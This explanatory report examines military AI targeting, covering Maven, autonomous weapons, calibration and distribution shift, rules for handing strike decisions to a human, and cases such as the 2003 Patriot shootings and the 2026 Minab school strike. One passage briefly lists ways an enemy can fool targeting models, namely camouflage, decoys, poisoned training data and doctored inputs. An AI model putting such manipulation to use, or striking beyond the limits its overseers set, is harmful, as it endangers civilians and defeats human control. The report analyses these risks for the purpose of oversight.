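# Handing lethal decisions to a human when military AI is unsure of its own performance

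## What military AI decides, and what it means for it to be unsure of itself

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in two main ways to choose targets. Some software helps people choose by searching drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, marking likely targets, ranking them and proposing a weapon for each. Other software runs on the weapon itself, selects a target and attacks without a further human decision. Much of the newer software of both kinds uses machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from many examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Such a program tends to work well in conditions that resemble its examples but can fail badly in others. Engineers, officers and lawyers disagree about what should happen when conditions become unfamiliar during an operation, including whether a human should take over the decision.

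### One target, from first detection to damage assessment

Suppose American forces are looking for a mobile missile launcher that stands at the edge of a wood. Their main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published a detailed description of the system, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Militaries divide targeting in different ways, but five steps are enough here: finding, identifying, deciding, striking and assessing.

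A drone films the wood. A computer-vision model, a program trained to recognise objects in images, picks out a shape, and a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen. AI finds most of the objects because people cannot keep up with the footage. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images. Video is also only one of many inputs. In 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

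In the identifying step, an analyst has to confirm or reject the label that comes with the box. Maven puts radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on the same map, so the analyst can check them against the picture. The staff also keep "no-strike" lists of places such as schools.

The next decision is whether to attack, and with what. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), citing the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes the human roles: a "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike, one staff section writes the plan and another turns it into orders. Maven's software shortens parts of this process by ranking the available aircraft and other weapons on factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target.

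The user then orders the strike from the same screen. The munition may steer itself for the last part of its flight. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives onto its target, could keep chasing a target an operator had selected even after the data link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. After the strike, the staff check the result with drones or satellites, estimate the damage with help from software, and decide whether to strike again.

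All this saves a great deal of labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the output of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, though much of its account of how the system works relies on Pentagon demonstrations and Palantir's own documents. Defense One, however, sees the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as a sign that targets now move through the process faster than people can check them.

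### Tools that recommend and weapons that act

Maven is a decision-support tool, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date such tools to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. (An engagement is one use of force against one target.) The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses nearly these words, and so does the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the provisional text of the UN expert group that has been negotiating on such weapons in Geneva. The definition does not require AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts even a mine as an autonomous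 weapon, since a sensor triggers it and no person picks the victim. A missile that merely locks on to a target a human has chosen does not qualify.

According to the ICRC, whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. That person can control it only beforehand, through operating bounds, which are limits on target type, area, duration and number of engagements.

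Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support tool does harm only if a person acts on it. How much protection that person adds depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. An analyst who approves every yellow box formally makes the decision but has little influence on the outcome. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the distinction between tool and weapon can be unclear in practice.

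People usually describe human control in terms of a "loop", the cycle of decisions from detection to strike. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person approves. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that its operator must decide whether to attack or abort. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon proceeds unless someone stops it. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, can fire automatically while an operator watches and can cancel. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. Israel's Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars, dives on them and destroys them.

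The labels describe how a force uses a weapon at least as much as what the weapon can do. Anduril itself has marketed the Altius as having an operator *on* the loop, and Just Security notes that the drone could carry out the whole mission alone. Changing the settings or standing orders may be enough to move a weapon from one category to another. The category also affects what is left for a human to take over. The Altius operator already makes the decision and mainly needs to know whether to trust the drone's identification. The operator of a ship's gun has to notice trouble within seconds. A Harpy on its way to a radar has no operator who could take over the decision.

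### Two kinds of uncertainty

When people call an AI system "unsure", they may mean that it is uncertain about the target or about its own reliability. If the system rates an object as 70 percent likely to be a tank, the object could still be a lorry, and the operator can send the drone round for another look. But the system's percentages may be meaningless in this terrain, and if they are, the operator has no reason to trust even a reading of 99 percent. The dispute over handing decisions to humans is mostly about this uncertainty over reliability.

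A small image classifier shows how the two come apart. Say it has three labels, tank, lorry and bus. For each picture it computes a raw score z for every label and turns the scores into percentages with a standard formula, the softmax:

share of label k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j)

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 convert to about 84 percent tank, 11 percent lorry and 4 percent bus. Raw scores of −6, −8 and −9 convert to the same percentages, because only the gaps between the scores matter. The second set of scores is far lower for every label, which may be a hint that the picture resembles none of them, but the percentages don't show this. The percentages must also add up to 100, so if the picture shows a combine harvester, this classifier will still divide all of it among tank, lorry and bus, because it has no other labels.

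Engineers can still check whether the percentages deserve belief. They collect many pictures for which they know the right answer and compare stated confidence with results. If the classifier was right in about 900 of the 1,000 cases where it showed 90 percent, and in about 700 of the 1,000 where it showed 70, it has good calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In symbols, for every level of confidence p:

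P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Calibration is different from accuracy. A classifier that gives 60 percent confidence for every picture and is right six times in ten is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. A calibration test also applies only to the kind of pictures used in it.

Now suppose the engineers trained and tested the classifier on pictures of European forest, and the army sends it to a desert. The light is different, dust covers the vehicles, and hot ground changes what the infrared camera records. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained and tested on and those it now meets. In an invented example, the classifier might still mark 1,000 objects in the desert "90 percent tank" when only about 550 are tanks. A commander who relies on the forest test would expect 100 mistakes and get 450.

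In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) use the same example of a targeting model trained in forest that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They present it as a scenario and give no figure for the loss of accuracy, but they describe the underlying weakness, "brittleness", as well documented. A brittle model's performance can drop quickly outside its training data, sometimes because of changes that a human would expect to be irrelevant. They add that developers may train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, and that these adjustments can make it worse in other places that the training data covered.

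The desert operator lacks a competence signal, which is a system's own estimate of how likely it is to do its current task correctly in the present conditions. A crude version might compare the colours and heat patterns in the current video with those in the training pictures, and show "labels right about half the time here" next to "90 percent tank". The competence signal also needs calibration, and it may be miscalibrated in the same places as the classifier.

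Designers can use such a signal to trigger a handover, in which the machine transfers a pending decision to a human operator. For example, an armed drone could be allowed to engage on its own only while its competence signal stays above 80 percent. If the signal fell to 55 percent over the desert, the drone would break off its attack run and send the operator an alert with its pictures, and the operator would decide whether to attack. In a decision-support tool, where a person formally decides anyway, the software would withdraw its label and leave the analyst to identify the object from the raw image.

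Take-over time runs from the alert until the operator understands the situation and can act on it. If the operator needs 40 seconds and the vehicle will reach a village in 20, the drone must do something before the operator is ready. A system's safe default is what it does if no human answers in time, usually holding fire or aborting. "Safe" here refers mainly to the people the system might hit by mistake. A ship's gun that holds fire when a missile is coming in endangers the crew.

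### What is in service in late 2026

Decision-support tools are in use on a very large scale. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports from a Pentagon conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The growth came with the American air campaign against Iran, in which, officials told the conference, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The total does not show how many targets the software found first, or how long anyone looked at each.

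Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes two tools that Israel has used in Gaza. The Gospel reportedly selects buildings and other structures. Lavender generates lists of people and at one point held 37,000 potential targets. Analysts review the output, and a more senior intelligence officer can then confirm a strike.

Autonomous weapons remain rarer, and according to the ICRC, militaries typically use them only against missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening. *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (Gulf News, 2026), an AFP report from November 2026, cites analysts who say that Russia has used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that American forces have used them in Iran. Just Security had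 found no reports of the United States fielding offensive autonomous weapons. These sources may disagree partly because they define "autonomous" differently. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Geneva talks in November ended with an agreement to hold more talks and no firm commitment to restrict the weapons.

The forces that field a military AI system still largely decide the rules for when it has left the conditions it was built for, and there are three competing views of what those rules should be. The first is that the system should monitor its own competence and hand the decision to a human when the competence signal falls too low. The second is that humans should keep meaningful control at all times, which means that a person with enough time, information and authority decides on each use of force or closely governs it, regardless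 of the system's assessment of itself. The third is that commanders should set the operating bounds before activation and let the weapon act or abort within them, with no handover in the middle of a fight.

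## Why unrecognised unreliability is dangerous when conditions change fast

All three views respond to the danger that a system's accuracy can drop during an operation while the people using it carry on as before. A tool known to be poor does less harm, because staff can check its output, use it only for easy targets or turn it off. If a tool gets worse but looks the same, staff have no reason to take these precautions and keep working at the pace its earlier accuracy allowed.

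### How a fault goes unnoticed

An AI system's accuracy often drops because of changes outside the software, such as when the fighting moves from farmland into a town, snow covers the vehicles, or a unit swaps one camera for another. The screen can still show 90 percent confidence after accuracy has dropped.

Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described one such failure in 2021, according to Patrick Tucker's report for Defense One. Simpson said an experimental targeting model had learned to find a single missile using data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. When the model received data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data.

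Snow also reduced Maven's accuracy. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. The published figures don't include the model's confidence, and the models have probably improved since. Armed forces seldom publish how their systems perform in conditions that don't suit them, so there is little public evidence of this kind.

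A system can also be wrong when it reports very high confidence. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes an experiment in which image classifiers reported more than 99.6 percent confidence that pictures showed animals or other objects, though people see the pictures as static or wavy lines. The researchers made the pictures to fool the classifiers, so the result does not show how often such errors occur by accident.

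In many civilian uses, the results soon expose a fault like this. If a weather model wrongly forecasts sun, forecasters know the next day. The results of a strike are harder to check, because cloud may hide the site, a burnt lorry can look much like a burnt launcher, and the people who know what was inside the building are on the enemy's side. The military may never learn of targets that the software missed.

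Even when the images are clear, the lesson may not reach the people choosing the next targets. The Pentagon normally assesses damage in three stages, the last of which combines all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Analysts finished the first two within a week of the strike on the school in Minab, but the Pentagon had not ordered the third by early July, four months later, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced the third stage. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, though commanders still ordering strikes could have used it.

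Every copy of the software has the same faults. Scharre recounts how eight F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, because of a fault that testers had missed. People's mistakes vary more. If three analysts each independently misread one picture in five, all three will misread the same picture only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Three copies of a model with the same error rate will all misread the same picture 20 percent of the time. Real analysts share training and databases, so their mistakes overlap too, but usually less completely.

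An enemy can make the problem worse. Suppose a model finds 98 percent of vehicles in the open but only 40 percent of those under camouflage nets. If nine in ten test pictures show vehicles in the open, the model scores about 92 percent overall. Once the enemy works out that covered vehicles survive, it covers all of them and the figure drops to 40 percent, with no change to the software. The enemy can also use decoys, which the model mistakes for real targets, to draw fire onto the wrong objects. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to guarantee humans a minimum time to decide, lists other methods, including corrupted training data, inputs doctored to mislead a model, and electronic warfare. An enemy who finds a trick that works will want to keep it secret, so a test score may become misleading within months without the model's operators knowing.

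### What six unnoticed hours cost

Take an invented decision-support tool that makes 100 recommendations an hour. In testing, 2 percent were wrong. The weather turns, the error rate rises to 20 percent, and the staff discover this after six hours. The number of errors is the hourly output times the error rate times the hours until discovery:

expected: 100 × 0.02 × 6 = 12 errors

actual: 100 × 0.20 × 6 = 120 errors

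The fault has therefore caused 108 extra errors. The staff cannot tell which of the 600 recommendations those are, so after the discovery they have to review all of them, including any that led to strikes.

A faster tool, or more copies of it, would make more errors in the same time. At 400 recommendations an hour, the tool would reach 120 errors in an hour and a half. If four headquarters each ran a copy at the original speed, in the same weather, the copies would make 480 errors in six hours. These rates are not far from real ones. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about 42 an hour.

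Suppose another tool is also wrong 20 percent of the time, but its commander knows this. The commander could have analysts check every recommendation. If each check takes three minutes and catches nine errors in ten, checking all 600 recommendations would take 30 hours of work, or five analysts for the whole six hours. Twelve errors would get through, as many as the good tool would have made with no checks. If the commander cannot spare five analysts, they can switch the tool off until the weather clears.

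Spot checks could shorten the delay. Suppose analysts check ten random recommendations each hour and raise an alarm if they find two or more errors. At the old error rate, they would raise a false alarm in fewer than 2 percent of hours. At the new rate, they would have about a 62 percent chance of raising the alarm in the first hour, when the tool would have made only about 20 errors. But the analysts need evidence from outside the tool and its database, because if they compare a recommendation with the outdated record that produced it, they will find nothing wrong.

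Analysts will reject some of the wrong recommendations before they lead to a strike. An autonomous weapon has no such check, but its ammunition and range limit the harm it can do. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before anyone can correct it. This potential increases with the weapon's power and speed, the ammunition it carries, the area it can reach and the time until correction. A drone that dives onto its target can make only one mistake, but one that returns to base and rearms can repeat it. Scharre argues that a human who approves each engagement may not prevent the first error but can stop the weapon from repeating it. This assumes the human can tell from the results that the first engagement was an error.

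### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot. The Patriot used rules written by engineers, not machine learning, but its operators had the same difficulty telling a wrong label from a right one.

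The display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery itself. According to the British board of inquiry's 2004 report, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. Engineers had set the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles to cover types from around the world, far more than Iraq was likely to have, so an aircraft coming in to land could fit them. The crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

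The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that it operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, later wrote that the Patriot had misclassified tracks in tests before the war. So some people in the Army knew of the weakness, but the crews who had a minute to decide had not learned to watch for it.

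The cause of the Hornet shooting is less clear. The battery mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. One unproven explanation is that the radars of neighbouring Patriot units interfered with each other and created a false track.

A competence signal could plausibly have saved the Tornado. The software could have shown that the label was based on the flight path, that the missile category was very broad and that the lack of a transponder reply proved little. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. With the Hornet, the software would have had to detect a false track, perhaps by comparing it with other radars, and a ballistic missile leaves very little time for that.

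### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that the strike killed 168 children and 14 adults, while Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible, and Just Security notes that no other country in the conflict is known to operate Tomahawks.

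The probable cause is old data. The school building had once been part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command worked out the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) records. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but entered this in a tool with no link to the military's official target database, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Nobody updated the database, although staff reviewed the building several times. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, mentions a 2018 satellite image that showed a football pitch and playground markings. An Associated Press analysis carried by the Las Vegas television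 station KTNV also found features visible from the air that could have marked the school as a civilian site.

Reports differ on whether anyone received a warning. CNN's sources say that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of them told Cohen that the reason was "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources instead say that Maven did not flag the problem at Minab. In Erfan's summary, Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some Central Command personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

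Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one program and the people building lists in Maven never saw them. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so outsiders cannot check. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but the findings in the article include old intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that in recent years US forces had relied on several intelligence sources and on teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and had confirmed that a target was lawful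 before approving a strike.

President Trump has conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces may have been to blame, but he has also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that there was at first confusion inside the government over why the school was on the target list. Another did not know whether officials had mistaken the building for an arms depot in the same area.

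Palantir later added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes these upgrades as a response to the strike. The new functions come close to a competence signal for data. But they can only compare records that Maven can access, so they would still miss the analyst's 2019 note unless the Pentagon connects its databases.

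A competence signal from an image-recognition model would probably not have helped, because there is no public account of a model mislabelling the school. A signal based on the age of the data would have suited the case well, since the imagery was about seven years old. If CNN's sources are right, such a warning already existed and commanders proceeded despite it. They were already making the decision, so handing it to a human would have changed little. A rule that blocked the strike until someone had looked at a recent image might have changed the outcome.

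### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed the episode in September, citing four anonymous sources, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces long extracts from CNN's story. Armed personnel were getting ready and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence report. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

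The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and that Central Command did not immediately comment. No one has publicly explained how the analyst used the chatbot, whether it expressed any doubt, or what made officials look again. The account rests on anonymous sources, and the remark about nearly starting a war is one person's judgement.

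A competence signal could have helped here, but only if it had reached the officers planning the boarding along with the claim. If the chatbot had told the analyst that it was guessing, and the analyst had left that out, the officers would still have read a statement about nuclear components with no caveat. A note that the identification came from a chatbot and that nobody had confirmed it might have prompted the closer look before the aircraft took off.

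### Human intelligence fails too

War was uncertain, and people made deadly mistakes in it, long before AI. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had mistaken the building for the offices of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. No AI was involved, but the error was very similar to what apparently went wrong in Minab. According to The Decoder, US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

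Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, accepts part of this point. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," Schneider told Keating. Such officers fail to question where their information comes from or to tell colleagues how uncertain it is. Schneider worries that AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on. The ship report seems to fit that description, judging from CNN's account.

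The reply is strong against anyone who blames Minab on AI alone. It is weaker against the concern that a fast tool can repeat an unnoticed fault many times, because slow human work limits how many mistakes a staff can make before somebody notices. Suppose a staff without the tool picks 100 targets a day and gets 10 percent wrong, while a staff with it picks 1,000 and gets 5 percent wrong. The tool halves the error rate, but the number of mistakes rises from 10 a day to 50. If the force would have attacked all 1,000 targets anyway, over ten days instead of one, the tool still prevents 50 mistakes. If most of the extra strikes happen only because the tool makes them easy, it adds to the harm.

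Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, thinks leaders have often failed to ask whether the extra strikes are worth making. He told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

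## The case for handing over when the system reports low competence

People who favour a handover point out that machines and humans tend to make mistakes in different situations. A machine's mistakes are concentrated in conditions unlike those it was trained on. A human analyst who has never seen a tank under snow may still recognise one, but may also miss something obvious in the four-hundredth routine picture of a shift. If the machine handles the cases it is good at and passes the doubtful ones to a person, the two together should make fewer mistakes than either alone.

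An invented example shows how large the gain could be. Suppose 1,000 objects come up in a day, 800 in familiar conditions and 200 in unfamiliar ones. The machine correctly identifies 96 percent of objects in familiar conditions but only 60 percent in unfamiliar ones. A human analyst correctly identifies 88 percent in both.

machine alone: 800 × 0.04 + 200 × 0.40 = 112 errors

analyst alone: 1,000 × 0.12 = 120 errors

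machine for the familiar, analyst for the rest: 800 × 0.04 + 200 × 0.12 = 56 errors

The handover halves the errors, and it gives the analyst five times as long for each object because there are 200 to look at instead of 1,000. But the reduction in errors depends on handing over the right 200. If the machine chose them at random, the pair would make about 114 errors, slightly more than the machine alone.

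The competence signal doesn't have to be very accurate to help. Say it catches only half of the unfamiliar cases and sends the analyst 100 familiar ones by mistake. The analyst and the machine together would then make 92 errors, 20 fewer than the machine alone.

In laboratory tests, machines and people err on different pictures. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), gave people and image classifiers the same photographs with 12 kinds of distortion, such as visual noise and low contrast. People coped better with nearly all of them. A classifier trained on one distortion could beat people on that one and still do very badly on the others. A follow-up led by Geirhos, *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), found that the best newer models matched or beat people on most of the distorted pictures but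 still made their mistakes on different ones. The case for a handover depends only on that difference. But these were photographs of everyday objects that nobody was trying to hide.

### From smudged letters to learning to defer

The mathematics comes from machines that read printed text. C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked it out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Faced with a smudged letter, a reading machine can guess, or it can refuse and leave the letter to a clerk. Engineers call the refusal the reject option. Chow showed that the machine should accept its best guess when

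P(best guess is right) ≥ 1 − t

and reject the letter otherwise. Here t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error, if correct readings cost nothing. If a misread letter does ten times as much harm as a call on the clerk's time, t is 0.1, and the machine should reject everything below 90 percent.

Chow also showed that each extra rejection prevents fewer errors as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 90 percent, the machine would have got about one in ten of the letters that just miss it wrong, so it avoids one error for every ten extra letters it sends to the clerk. At 99 percent, it avoids one error per hundred. A very high threshold therefore soon overwhelms the clerk while preventing few additional errors.

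The rule assumes that the machine's probabilities are right and that every rejection costs the same. The second assumption is reasonable for a clerk with a magnifying glass, but an analyst may be excellent at some kinds of picture and hopeless at others. Researchers have since developed methods known as "learning to defer", in which a system learns from records of a person's past decisions which cases that person handles better. The rule becomes: hand over case x when

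P(human is right on x) > P(machine is right on x)

This difference from Chow's rule can decide whether a handover helps. Suppose there are 100 night pictures taken through smoke and 100 daylight pictures of vehicles with unusual ambulance markings. The machine is right on 70 percent of the smoke pictures and the analyst on 55 percent. On the ambulance pictures, the machine is right 85 percent of the time and the analyst 97 percent. Alone, the machine makes 45 errors. If it hands over whatever it is less than 80 percent sure of, the analyst gets the smoke pictures and the pair makes 60 errors. The total drops to 33 if the machine instead hands over the ambulance pictures, where the analyst is better. The main lesson of this research is therefore to hand over where the human has the advantage, and the machine's own doubt is only a rough guide to where that is.

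Madras, Pitassi and Zemel tested the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) on records of criminal defendants and hospital patients, with simulated human decision-makers. Systems that learned to defer made the combined decisions more accurate or fairer, even when the simulated humans were inconsistent or biased. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train the classifier and the handover rule together. One of their tests used an artificial expert that recognised some categories of image perfectly and guessed at the rest. The system had to learn from the expert's answers which images to pass on.

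An armed force that wanted to do this would need similar records of how its own analysts did on pictures for which the right answer is now known. Exercises could supply some of them. But conditions that are new to the machine may also be new to the analysts, so the records will be thinnest where they are most needed. Without records, a force has to use Chow's simpler assumption that asking a human always carries the same penalty.

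### Working out when to ask

Consider a drone that has found a vehicle and can strike, hold fire or ask its operator. Let q be the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target. On an arbitrary scale, a wrongful strike costs 100 and a missed threat costs 20. Asking costs 6, which covers the harm from the delay and the mistakes the operator will still make. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are:

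strike: 100 × (1 − q)

hold fire: 20 × q

ask: 6

The drone should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Striking has a lower expected loss than asking when 100 × (1 − q) is below 6, so when q is above 0.94. Holding fire has a lower expected loss than asking when 20 × q is below 6, so when q is below 0.30. Between 0.30 and 0.94, the drone should hand the decision to a human. At q = 0.70, for example, the expected loss is 30 for striking, 14 for holding fire and 6 for asking.

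As the expected loss from asking rises, the band of q in which asking is the best choice narrows from both sides. The band closes when that loss reaches about 16.7, which is the expected loss of both striking and holding fire at q = 100/120, or about 0.83. Above that level, asking is never the best choice.

| Cost of asking | Hold fire | Hand over | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.94 | above 0.94 |
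| 14 | below 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.86 | above 0.86 |
| more than 16.7 | below 0.83 | never | above 0.83 |

The last row should worry supporters of the handover. Asking has a greater downside when the operator is busy or the target is about to disappear, and if a sandstorm makes 20 drones alert one operator at once, the last alert will wait a long time. Under the rule, a drone at q = 0.90 that would ask on a quiet day strikes by itself in these conditions. If no human could take the decision, it would strike even at q = 0.84, where about one strike in six would be wrongful.

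A designer could defensibly keep the strike threshold at 0.94 in all cases and have the drone hold fire below it when asking a human is too slow. But holding fire is the better option all the way up to 0.94 only if a wrongful strike is assigned a loss of about 313 rather than 100.

People disagree about what weight to give each error, and about whether to assign weights at all. Someone who thinks a wrongful strike is 50 times as bad as a missed threat, instead of five times, would give it a weight of 1,000, and the drone would then need a q above 0.994 to strike without asking. Soldiers who come under fire from a missed launcher may think 20 is far too low for a missed threat. Many people would also refuse to put civilian deaths on the same scale as military advantage. The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians whatever the gain. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions,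 which the United States has not ratified, requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not define "doubt" as a percentage.

The usual reply is that every rule about when to fire involves a trade-off, whether or not anyone writes it down. An officer who allows strikes at "high confidence" has accepted some number of wrongful strikes for each threat destroyed. A written figure at least lets lawyers and commanders argue over it before the operation. This is a good argument for publishing the assumptions behind a threshold, but it doesn't settle what the figures should be or whether a machine should apply them.

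### When the reported number is wrong

The calculation also depends on q, which the drone can only estimate. Suppose it reports 0.97 when the true figure is 0.80. Because 0.97 is above 0.94, the drone strikes. Its estimate implies an expected loss of 3, but the true expected loss is 20. The loss would have been 6 for asking and 16 for holding fire. The inflated estimate prevents the handover, so nobody is alerted.

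General Simpson described an experimental targeting model with a reported accuracy of 90 percent and a real accuracy of about 25 percent. If the reported 90 percent served as q, the outcome could depend heavily on the penalty assigned to asking a person. With a penalty of 6, the case would fall inside the handover band and a person would look at it. With a penalty of 14, the weapon would strike, at a real expected penalty of 75, compared with 5 for holding fire.

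Designers can use the competence signal to correct q. Say that when the classifier shows 97 percent, it is right 97 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 50 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones. If the competence signal gives a 90 percent chance that conditions are familiar, then

q = 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.923

and the drone hands over. In fact the signal would have to give familiar conditions a chance of about 94 percent before the drone could strike without asking. Even a modest doubt about reliability is enough to bring in the operator, which is how supporters want the system to behave.

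But the competence signal can also be wrong. If it gives a 99 percent chance of familiar conditions when the drone is over unfamiliar ground, q is 0.965 and the drone strikes a target that is as likely to be unlawful as lawful. A safety margin, such as a strike threshold of 0.98, would catch this error and other small ones, but not errors as large as those of the classifiers that assigned more than 99.6 percent confidence to pictures of static. Engineers can measure calibration, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA has funded work on machines that assess their own competence. Still, the case for handing over on the basis of such signals weakens quickly if they fail in the same conditions as the classifier.

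On the earlier figures, a signal that catches half of the unfamiliar cases is better than none if everything else stays the same. But the signal may also change how people behave. If the commander takes the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong and stops the spot checks, the unit could end up worse off than with no signal.

### How far American policy already goes

The Pentagon has had a similar rule since 2012. The original Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required weapons with autonomous functions to complete an engagement in the time the commander and operator intended. A weapon that could not do so had to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input" before continuing.

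The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this choice and adds limits on geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the limits on time. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

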